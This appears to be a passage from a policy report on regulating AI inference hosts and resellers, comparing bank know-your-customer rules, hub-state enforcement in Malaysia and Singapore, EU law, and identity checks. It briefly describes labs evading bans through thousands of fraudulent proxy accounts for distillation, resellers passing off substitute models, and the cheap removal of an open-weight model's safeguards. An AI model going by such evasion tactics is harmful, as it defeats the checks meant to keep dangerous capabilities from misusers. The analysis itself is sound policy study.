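### Where the comparison breaks down

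FATF's Recommendation 16 sets a common standard for what a cross-border payment message must contain, so a bank's software can screen the names and stop a message with a blank field. FATF tightened the recommendation in June 2025 to give banks a clearer picture of who is sending and receiving money, according to *FATF enhances transparency in payments*, a notice from Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF. No comparable standard obliges a reseller to say who wrote a prompt. A host could require a reseller to attach a fixed code to each user's requests. The host could then see patterns in a user's requests without learning the user's name, but each host would have to negotiate this separately, and a reseller could cheat by giving one user several codes, much as Danske's clients used several companies.

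Banks also keep records, so the Department of Justice could add up Danske's payments years after they happened. A request for information about a prompt is of little use if neither the host nor the reseller has kept it, and some hosts advertise a promise not to keep prompts. Copying the bank rules would therefore first require a duty to log prompts, which many of those hosts' customers would oppose.

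Another gap is that most kinds of AI misuse carry no duty to report and have no central body to receive reports. American banks report suspicious activity to FinCEN, which can put together what several banks have seen separately. Other countries have similar financial intelligence units, and these can exchange information.

The secrecy of bank reports would also need rethinking. An American bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. Morrison Foerster reports that regulators reminded banks in September 2026 that they may still discuss the underlying transactions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest monitoring systems alert the customer, so a bank-style reporting duty would need a separate channel for cases when the customer is the suspect.

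The $5,000 threshold also carries over poorly. The size of a transaction is a rough guide to how much harm it could do, but the length of a prompt is not, since one short answer about a pathogen may matter more than a million words of translation. The test of whether activity is out of character for the customer carries over better, provided the host knows what the customer is supposed to be doing.

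The largest difference is that a supplier's refusal would restrict an AI host less than it restricted Danske. Danske's branch needed an American bank to process its non-resident customers' dollar payments, and when one bank closed the account, Danske had to persuade another. A host that loses access to an American developer's closed models can download an open-weight one such as Kimi K3. If it loses its chip supplier, it can keep running the chips it has and may be able to buy Chinese ones later. Refusal would barely affect a host that is content with its existing chips and a free model.

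Even the dollar system can be bypassed. Much of Huione's business ran on cryptocurrency, and the group issued its own dollar-linked token, which it advertised as impossible to freeze. The ban on correspondent accounts makes it harder for Huione to convert its money into ordinary dollars, but it does not shut down the token.

### When banks would rather drop a customer

Holding a bank responsible for its respondents gives it a reason to have fewer of them. FATF uses the term "de-risking" for ending or restricting relationships with whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it. FATF wrote the 2016 guidance largely in response to this practice. Correspondent accounts carry trade payments, charitable donations and money migrants send home, so a country whose banks lose these accounts may be partly cut off from all three. FATF also worried that the money would move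 into less regulated channels, which would make laundering easier.

A survey of banks and money-transfer firms found that banks closed accounts for several reasons, including low profits, the size of fines, the cost of complying with conflicting rules and confusion over "know your customer's customer". The fines alone are good reason for caution. FinCEN's penalty against Bank of America was $1.2 billion, and few small foreign banks could bring in enough business to justify even a small share of that risk.

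The same arithmetic would apply to AI suppliers. Suppose that vetting a host properly costs a cloud provider $40,000 a year, whatever the host's size. A host that brings in $5 million in profit is worth vetting, while one that brings in $30,000 is not, however honest it is. Small hosts in countries with weak supervision would lose access first, along with their resellers and the resellers' users. Some of these users would turn to hosts that keep no logs or run a downloaded model themselves. The large clouds would gain business from smaller rivals that could not find a supplier.

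Bitdeer's address block, which shuts out the student in Beijing, is a small example of de-risking that has already happened.

FATF also describes a "cascade" in which a respondent drops its own riskiest customers to stay on good terms with its correspondent. For AI this is partly the aim, since a host should drop a reseller that shields criminals. But a host that fears losing its chips might also drop resellers that serve security researchers or people in politically awkward countries, because their traffic produces more alerts. A rule could limit this by stating how far down the chain each firm must look. The November rule's phrase "direct or indirect access" leaves that uncertain, as "know your customer's customer" did for banks.

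FATF asks banks to try milder steps before closing an account, such as refusing a single transaction or limiting services, and to consider giving notice so that the respondent can find another bank. Notice is fair to an honest host with thousands of lawful users. But U.S. Bank 1 gave Danske 90 days' notice, and within that time Danske opened an account at U.S. Bank 3, which did not know why Danske needed it. A supplier that ends a relationship over misuse would need to be able to tell the next supplier why, and antitrust or privacy law may make this difficult.

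## The case for regulation by the state where the servers or the users are

A supplier that no longer trusts a host can stop selling to it, but it cannot search the host's offices, seize its servers or prosecute its managers. Only the authorities of the state where the host operates can do that, and the governments of hub states want to decide for themselves how to police the companies in their territory. The state where the users live also has a claim to regulate, because a foreign service that sells to its residents is doing business there.

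### Who may accuse a host

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this position the day after Washington announced its November rule, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). He also promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to get around such controls, and offered to help American officials carry out checks. In June 2025, they had checked goods and documents at the cloud company Megaspeed. Under this arrangement, American officials have no right to enter a Singapore business and rely on the government's help to do so.

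Hub governments also object to being placed under general suspicion. The November rule treats Singapore and Malaysia as places with a higher risk of diversion. Wong pointed out that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. This gap is not by itself evidence of smuggling, but it means that Singapore's customs officers never see most of the chips sold to Singapore on paper and are poorly placed to say where they end up.

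Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, made a similar argument on 18 November, when he said that Malaysia had received no proof that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips and that he wanted names and shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The American bureau can act on less evidence. When it blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. A prosecutor who has to prove a crime and a licensing officer who may act on a risk can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company without either being wrong.

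Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that it, too, had received little help with its investigations from the US Justice Department and the FBI, despite repeated requests (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

### Malaysia's permit is for chips on the move

Malaysia has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since 14 July 2025, after pressure from Washington. It used the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction that has a catch-all clause for goods not on the official control list. The trade ministry's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (MITI, 2025) requires anyone who wants to export an advanced AI chip, or move it through Malaysia, to notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know or suspect that someone will use it for such weapons. If the authorities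 let the shipment proceed, the exporter must then apply for a permit and attach a re-export licence from the country the chip came from. The directive covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, along with some slower ones, and the H100 is well above that threshold.

On a plain reading, an exporter need not notify anyone unless it has reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, as Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out. The law firm was unsure whether the ministry would insist on notice anyway. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* suggests that it does, because exporters are instructed to submit the form whenever a chip meets the technical specification. A company that relied on the narrower reading would risk a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million),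 or up to half that if the breach was unintentional.

The form checks the identity of the chips' recipient by asking for the end user, that user's country and address, whether it is a military body or has been sanctioned, and what it will do with the chips. The guideline also lists warning signs, such as a buyer that is a shell company or an unusually large order for a data centre with no clear purpose. It mentions know-your-customer checks only as a "tip".

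Malaysia notified the licensing requirement to the World Trade Organization in July 2026 as a measure in force (WTO 2026, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*). But it applies only to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. If a Johor data centre imports 800 H100s, keeps them on site and rents them to a laboratory in Shenzhen, nobody has to file the form. The directive does not require the data centre to identify the laboratory or find out what it does with the chips.

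Johari acknowledged the gap in November, when reporters asked about Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed that had allegedly sent Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the company bought the chips for its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". He was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of chips.

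Those records alone would show the ministry which company runs each site, but not who that company's customers are. Johari said the aim was to ensure that companies imported restricted chips for domestic use and not for re-export. By that standard, a chip in Johor that processes questions from users in Shenzhen might well be in domestic use, since it has not left the country.

### Singapore and the Gulf states

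Singapore's investigators have concentrated on lies told to obtain hardware. In February 2025, its police and customs began investigating several companies over possible false declarations when buying servers. In such a case, the authorities can punish a buyer who lied about where the servers were going, but a host that told its supplier the truth and then rented the machines to anyone who paid would have made no false declaration.

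Singapore is still working out how to share responsibility for the risks of the models themselves. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, compared the task to aviation safety, where manufacturers, airlines and international bodies each have a part, but said nobody yet knew what the equivalent for AI would look like. Singapore has discussed with Norway and Finland how to report safety incidents, and in October it agreed to technical exchanges between Anthropic and Singapore's AI safety institutions. These efforts could help officials learn about misuse, but they do not oblige a host to look for it or to identify customers.

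In the Gulf, the most important commitments are between governments. The Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China concerns the country's choice of partners. It does not by itself specify which documents a host in Abu Dhabi must collect from a customer or what the host must do about a suspicious prompt.

A draft Global AI Hub Law, which Saudi Arabia put out for consultation in April 2025, would let a foreign state's law govern certain data centres on Saudi soil under agreements between the two countries. A foreign government could then be confident that its own rules protected its data in Riyadh. Duties to identify customers and monitor use would depend on the foreign law, so a data centre under American law and one under Chinese law in the same city might have quite different duties. Saudi Arabia would still control the land, the power supply and the police.

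### How the hubs answered Washington

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore told its companies to resist the November rule. Johari said that data centres should comply, but asked the American authorities to clarify the licensing rules and how they apply to services for third parties. Malaysia planned to pass the requirements on to all 117 approved data-centre projects. Singapore's ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies (Xinhua 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Teo met the head of the American bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and they agreed to work on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. Brazil's government was also assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília 2026, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*).

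Malaysia went further a week later. On 24 November its investment agency prepared to advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies, as Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. This was the closest Malaysia had come to telling hosts whom they could serve, but it was only advice, and the United States had chosen the companies.

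The episode also shows why local knowledge matters. The American list placed three of the seven companies in Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian subsidiary. The ministry replied that, according to its investment agency's records, PT Megaspeed was not a Malaysian company and neither operated a data centre in the country nor rented space in one.

The hubs have made these decisions under some pressure. Stan notes that the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions and further licence rules. Malaysia also depends heavily on the industry. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35 percent, of all the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports. The United States was the largest foreign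 investor across all sectors, followed by China and Singapore.

A Malaysian minister who wants to keep that money therefore has reason to act against a few notorious companies without questioning other companies' customers. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never materialise under the new rules, because operators had reserved much of it for Chinese clients. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but strict local customer checks would threaten some of the same contracts.

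### A hub with no duty, or no wish to enforce one

The Speedmatrix case tests the claim that the host state should decide. On 12 November Johari had no plans to investigate the company and could not identify a law it might have broken. By 18 November, two days after the United States announced its rule, Reuters was reporting that Malaysia was investigating the company. The next day a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

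The timing does not prove that American pressure caused the change, since the Nvidia scandal was also producing new allegations. But Malaysia's July 2025 directive had followed American pressure too. Both times, Malaysian officials already had the power to inspect and prosecute, and they acted after another government had made it harder not to. A supporter of territorial regulation can answer that Malaysia at least did something only it could do, since a foreign government cannot order Malaysian customs officers to go through old shipping records.

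If a hub declines to regulate, its own law does not stop a host from serving anonymous customers and keeping no logs. Other hubs then have less reason to be strict. Buildings and power lines cannot be moved out of Johor, but an inference customer can often switch to a host in another country by changing a web address and a password. A state that required passports from every user of a model would probably drive away criminals first, which is partly the aim, and then some honest customers who dislike handing over documents.

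A hub might also have reasonable grounds for not enforcing an American rule. The November rule depends on whether a customer is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, and Malaysia has no arms embargo against China. If its courts punished a Johor company merely for renting computers to a lawful business from Hangzhou, Malaysia would be adopting another country's foreign policy. The case for local enforcement is much stronger for ransomware or fraud, which most states already treat as crimes.

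### China's objection

China opposes the American controls. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, meaning the application of one country's law to conduct in another (Xinhua 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). The commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted (Global Times 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

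Only the commerce ministry's point about third countries overlaps with the hubs' case. A contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer has no American party, yet an American official can in effect forbid it. Singapore accepts that Washington has a legitimate interest in where American chips go and wants to help with the checks on its own terms, but the Chinese ministries object to the controls themselves. In June the commerce ministry had already urged the United States to end its "discriminatory measures" against China (Global Times 2026, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*). Neither ministry suggested who should identify customers or detect misuse instead.

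### What Europe asks of a host abroad

The European Union shows how the state where the users live can regulate a foreign host. Its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers online intermediaries that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The service must have a substantial connection to the EU, for example by having many users there or targeting people there, and merely being accessible from the EU is not enough. The AI Act likewise covers foreign developers that place general-purpose models on the European market, and their duties began to apply in August 2025.

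| Duty | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | Any intermediary that serves the EU but has no establishment there | Appoint a legal representative in an EU country, whom authorities can hold liable |
| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Hosting services | Let people report specific illegal content, and decide on each report |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Tell the authorities on learning of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety |
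| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Online marketplaces, except small ones | Collect traders' names, addresses and identity documents |
| AI Act, Article 54 | Developers of general-purpose models based outside the EU | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU; most open-source models are exempt |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay |

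Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they carry or store. The European approach therefore requires hosts to respond to what they learn but does not require them to search. In the hospital example, a hosting provider that came across evidence of a planned attack would have to alert the authorities because patients' lives could be at stake, but a provider that never looked would have nothing to report.

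It is also unclear how far the duties on hosting services apply to an inference host. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has provided, at the user's request. Server rental easily fits this definition. If a company answers a question and then deletes both the question and the answer, it stores almost nothing, and the user did not provide the answer. A host that keeps its customers' chat histories is closer to the definition. A host that keeps careful records may therefore have more legal duties than one that keeps no logs.

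The AI Act makes a model's developer responsible for reporting incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Kimi K3 is so large that it very probably exceeds this threshold, and models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption. If Moonshot offers K3 in Europe, it must therefore report serious incidents involving K3. But when an independent host runs K3, Moonshot has no logs and may learn of an incident from news reports. The host has the prompts, if anyone does, but it would not normally count as the developer unless it substantially changed the model.

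Neither law requires an inference host to identify its ordinary customers. The identity checks in Article 30 apply to sellers on consumer marketplaces, because a buyer who receives a dangerous product needs to know whom to sue.

Suppose the hypothetical Singapore company's reseller advertises in German and has thousands of German users. The reseller would then have good reason to expect European authorities to treat it as serving the EU, and good reason to appoint a representative there. But if all its users lived in Brazil and one of them used the model to attack a hospital in Hamburg, the Digital Services Act would give German regulators no authority over the reseller, because the Act applies based on where a service's users are, not where their victims are. The regulators would have to turn to Brazil, where the user is, Singapore, where the company is, or Malaysia, where the servers are.

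## The case against compulsory identity checks

The German regulators could find the hospital's attacker more easily if the reseller had copied the user's passport. Neither European law requires resellers to do that, and many organisations hope it never becomes a legal requirement.

Most opponents made their case in 2024, when the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify every foreign customer. Their arguments apply equally to firms that sell a model's answers. Few of them defend anonymity for its own sake. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group in Washington, supports the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American servers. i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized infrastructure firms, wants companies to focus on detecting abuse instead of collecting names.

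### Identity papers attract thieves

At the end of August 2026, a service called Nexus began advertising scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences on a Russian crime forum. In *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, Krebs (2026) traces the scans to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for other businesses. He searched Nexus for friends and relatives, with their permission, and found nine, each with a scan dated on or close to a day when they had travelled. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and another researcher had shown a licence at a Las Vegas cannabis shop.

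IDScan.net confirmed on 4 September that an intruder "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information (Markovic, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web*). It has not confirmed the sellers' figure of 153 million licences. Krebs found that figure plausible because a blank search of their collection returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each. The collection was still growing, by nearly 400,000 licences in one day.

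IDScan.net's customers are car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries, but an AI company that outsources its identity checks creates the same kind of store of identity data. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for its checks. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reported that some users objected when Anthropic updated its privacy policy to mention them.

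Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* covers a report that counted 88 such breaches, 37 of them between January 2024 and August 2026. Identity checks became much more common in those years, so the count doesn't show that individual checks have become riskier. Better encryption would not have prevented all of these thefts. In 2025, criminals bribed support staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase who could already open customers' identity documents as part of their work, according to Geudens (2026), *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*.

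Stolen documents also weaken the checks. Some Nexus records include infrared and ultraviolet images of both sides of a licence, which help anyone trying to pass as its owner.

Some users worry more about governments than about thieves. GNI (2024), a body that promotes free expression and privacy online, expects governments to order providers to hand over the customer records that a rule makes them keep. In a third-country hub, the government demanding the records may not be the one that wrote the rule. If the United States required a host in Abu Dhabi to keep copies of its users' passports, the Emirati authorities could demand them too, so an exiled journalist might reasonably decide not to sign up.

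i2Coalition raises a related problem for people who live under repressive governments. They rely on services that hide who they are, and a provider that cannot verify them may have to turn them away. CDT adds that a rule aimed at foreigners would reach Americans as well. A foreign visitor can get an American driving licence, so a customer who wants to prove American status may have to show a passport, a residence permit or possibly a birth certificate.

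### Proving a status without giving a name

A host often needs to know only one fact about a customer, such as whether the person lives in a country it may serve, and cryptography can prove that fact without revealing the person's name. An issuer, perhaps a passport office or a bank, checks the person's documents once and puts a signed credential on their phone. When the host asks about the fact, the phone sends a mathematical proof that a valid credential confirms it. The host can verify this proof, called a zero-knowledge proof, but learns nothing else. Some designs also produce a code for each person that stays the same at one host but differs at every other host, so a banned user cannot sign up again with the same credential.

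This largely answers the objection about theft from hosts, because hosts never receive the passports. It still relies on an issuer, however, and This Week in Security's *Papers, please* quotes academics who warn that the whole system is exposed if a central authority is breached, receives a subpoena or acts in bad faith. Using a passport office as the issuer would avoid creating a new store of documents to steal, since it already holds them, but the exiled journalist would then need a credential from the government they fled.

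Critics quoted in Foundation for Freedom Online's *Over 400 Cybersecurity and Privacy Experts Warn of Digital ID Threat* say that anonymous credentials do nothing to stop a company from asking for more information than it needs. Such credentials also make checks less accurate, because they are easy to lend or sell when the host never sees whose they are. *Age Verification Harms Users of All Ages* (2024), by the digital-rights group EFF, argues that no method of checking age, a simpler task, is both private and entirely accurate.

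The Commerce Department wanted records that investigators could use after an attack, but a proof of residence would give them no name to look for. If the issuer can reveal the name on request, the records are useful again, but the user has to trust the issuer. The proofs also suit individuals better than companies. A passport office can confirm where someone lives, but few registers could confirm who ultimately owns a company in Singapore, which the November rule requires hosts to find out.

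CDT proposes a much simpler remedy. Providers would promptly destroy the documents of customers who have proved they are American, and would keep less information about foreigners, for less than the proposed two years. A host could do this now, and a thief who broke in would find only a note that an American customer had passed the check.

### A million dollars before the first customer

The Commerce Department estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. i2Coalition responded with a survey in which global banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each review. A provider with 1,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend $39,000 annually by the Department's estimate and at least $500,000 by the banks' figures.

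The true cost probably lies between the two. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and a bank's review normally goes deeper than the proposed check. The Department's figure, however, leaves out much of the cost of building the system. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme. The estimate appeared in a submission meant to stop the rule, but companies whose sign-up pages were built to take a card payment would have to collect documents and live photographs, compare them and store the results securely for years.

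Most of that cost doesn't depend on how many customers a host has. A million dollars is a fifth of a year's revenue for a host that takes in $5 million, but hardly anything for Amazon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) described identity checks as especially burdensome to small businesses. A small host could save money by buying the checks from a specialist, but a few specialists would then hold everyone's documents, as IDScan.net did, and that could strengthen the first objection.

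i2Coalition also fears that identity checks would take money from misuse detection. Providers already compare an account's activity with its past behaviour, and attackers' methods change, so the tools need constant work. A host with three engineers that spends a year on passport uploads has a year less to spend on its abuse filters.

The export rules add another burden because hosts must work out what they mean. A week before Washington announced the November rule, Powers (2026) warned in *Mind the Gap*, published by the think tank CSIS, that the Commerce Department was stressing enforcement while engaging less with industry. A large cloud company has export lawyers who can ask how the Department counts tokens or make a defensible guess, but a small host is more likely to block whole countries, as Bitdeer did.

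Nobody seems to have measured that burden for small hosts. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters and received 31 substantive responses from senior export-compliance professionals, reached through three trade associations. Companies that employ such specialists are already better placed to comply than most of the hosts i2Coalition has in mind.

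### Checks that begin further up

A law could require identification only above a certain volume of use, as Egan and Heim proposed, or only for dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI does in its cybersecurity programme. Part of the industry would accept such limited checks. BSA, a trade association for software companies, told the Commerce Department that customer checks could play an important role if they targeted the most capable models.

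A volume threshold could exempt a small host that a capability threshold would cover. If checks began at the volume the November rule uses, equal to about 760 H100 chips, a host with 500 chips would need no programme, because it could not reach that volume even by renting every chip to one customer. Under a capability threshold, the same host would be exempt only while it served no dangerous models. If it offered a powerful open-weight model, it would need the same checks as a large cloud.

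| Customer or firm | Check on every account | Check above a large volume | Check for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exiled journalist with everyday questions | Must hand over papers | No check | No check |
| Host with 500 H100 chips | Pays for a full programme | Nothing to run | Pays only if it serves a dangerous model |
| Sanctioned company translating invoices | Must show papers, real or false | No check | No check |
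| Attacker running an open-weight model on a few rented machines | Must show papers, real or false | No check | No check, unless the chip provider knows which model is running |

High thresholds for identity checks answer the cost objection for small hosts and most of the privacy objection for ordinary users, but they also let through the sanctioned company and the hospital attacker. A host could still check every customer's name and payment details against a sanctions list. This costs little and requires no passport, but it works only on customers who sign up under their own names.

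Small providers could also share the work of preventing abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* describes a study of a "consortium" approach to the abuse-prevention programmes that would have exempted providers from identity checks. Under this approach, small hosts would spend their money on detecting misuse, as i2Coalition wants.

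### Leaving for a model that asks nothing

CDT and i2Coalition warned in 2024 that compulsory identity checks would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States, which might be less secure or easier for other governments to influence. Open-weight models have since improved so much that customers who dislike a check can also use those instead.

In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to the chairmen's foreword, companies choose these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026)).

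Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how three companies use Chinese AI models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 in computing. It told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model.

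None of these companies seems to have been avoiding an identity check. They are well known, and price and performance explain their choices. But the cases show that a customer can easily change models without dealing with the developer. According to the House report, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with any Chinese developer or had paid one.

However, a company that switches to a Chinese model may still run it on an American host. Airbnb's copies of Qwen run on the servers of a provider based in the United States, which could identify Airbnb as easily as before. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of displacement. They accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year, according to the House report, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. But these figures do not show where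 the models run, which could be on a server in Virginia, a rented machine in Johor or a laptop.

Supporters of checks can reply that the strongest open models are too large for most people to run. If a Kimi K3 service needs 40 H100 chips, slightly more than it takes to hold the weights, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, running the service all year would cost about $700,000. That is enough to keep most businesses with a host. If checks also began only above a high threshold, few of these customers would have a reason to leave.

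The same calculation is much less reassuring about criminals, because a weekend with K3 would cost about $3,800 at those prices. A criminal would still have to rent the chips, so an identity check by the chip provider could apply, but only if the law reaches that provider.

An attacker also does not always need a model as large as K3. The House chairmen report that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer on an American trade blacklist, could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Anyone who has paid to remove the safeguards can then give the altered model away for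 free.

Identity checks may keep dangerous capabilities from unverified users for only a few months. That delay could still be worthwhile, since defenders can use it to fix weaknesses. It is a better reason to check users of the newest closed models than to check everyone who uses an ordinary one.

Displacement can also make misuse harder to detect. The Russian operators of Dark Clark gave themselves away by writing their reports in ChatGPT. A passport check might have kept them out, or they might have passed it with someone else's passport. But if it had driven them to a private copy of an open-weight model, OpenAI would never have seen the reports.

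## Whether identity checks see through resellers, shell companies and proxy accounts

A host that asks for identity documents learns who opened an account, but it may still not know who uses it. The real customer can buy through a reseller, sign up as a shell company, or use accounts that somebody else opened. Evidence on how often this happens is patchy, and much of it comes from companies and governments with a stake in the answer. Nobody seems to have compared hosts that check passports with similar hosts that don't.

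### Twenty-four thousand accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

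Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, but the laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether those accounts are among the 24,000.

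The 16 million exchanges averaged fewer than 700 for each of the 24,000 accounts, as many as a busy programmer could send in a few weeks. Many of the prompts also looked harmless, such as requests for a careful data analysis with the reasoning shown. Anthropic would have learned little by inspecting accounts one at a time.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts with one another. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests. Those data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic needed payment details, network addresses and times of access to do this, but not passports.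 The 2024 American proposal would have made cloud providers keep those details, among other records.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each attribution, but its announcement contains no data that an outsider could use to check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories and used the announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

The disclosure is also weaker evidence about identity checks than the figure of 24,000 accounts suggests, because Anthropic does not report how many of those accounts had ever undergone one. It does show that a ban on Chinese customers does not keep them out if signing up is easy. Anthropic evidently thought stricter sign-up would help, since it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had used most. It also built tools to find coordinated activity across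 large numbers of accounts.

### The July accusation against Moonshot

In July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable. He attributed the claim to "our information" and gave no evidence in the passages that China Money Network quotes. He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had access to such chips in Thailand, "possibly" to train its models.

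Moonshot's reported denial covers distillation but does not address the accusation about chips in Thailand, though this omission is not an admission.

The dates leave room for doubt about the distillation claim. Fable went on sale in June and Moonshot released K3 on 17 July, so any copying through customer accounts must have happened in less than seven weeks, after Anthropic had tightened its checks. That is still possible. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

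If Kratsios is right on both points, Moonshot evaded two different controls. An identity check by Anthropic might have stopped the accounts but would not have affected the servers. For the servers, much depends on whether Moonshot bought or rented them. Moonshot would have needed an American licence to buy them, wherever they stood, because its headquarters are in China. It probably needed no licence to rent them until the November rule.

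### Resellers without names

Anthropic saw the proxy services from the supplier's side, while *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied similar services from the customer's side. It defines a "shadow API" as a service that sells access to closed models where the developer does not offer them, uses the seller's own credentials and does not disclose where it sends the requests.

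To find such services, the researchers started with papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 2,113 papers with public code, 92 called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. They found 17 services in total, which appeared in 187 papers.

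Individuals who gave no clear information about their identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration in China, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. The bank-style approach to nested accounts requires a host to learn about its reseller and trust the reseller to know its users, but the host could not learn enough about most of these sellers to do so.

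Zhang and colleagues tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. Each claimed to offer the same eight models, giving 24 combinations. The researchers sent each service probing questions and compared the answers with the known response patterns of many models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46 percent), the answers pointed to a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the answers matched the advertised model but deviated unusually far from it.

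| Service | Advertised models tested | Answers pointed to a different model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 2 |
| H | 8 | 4 |

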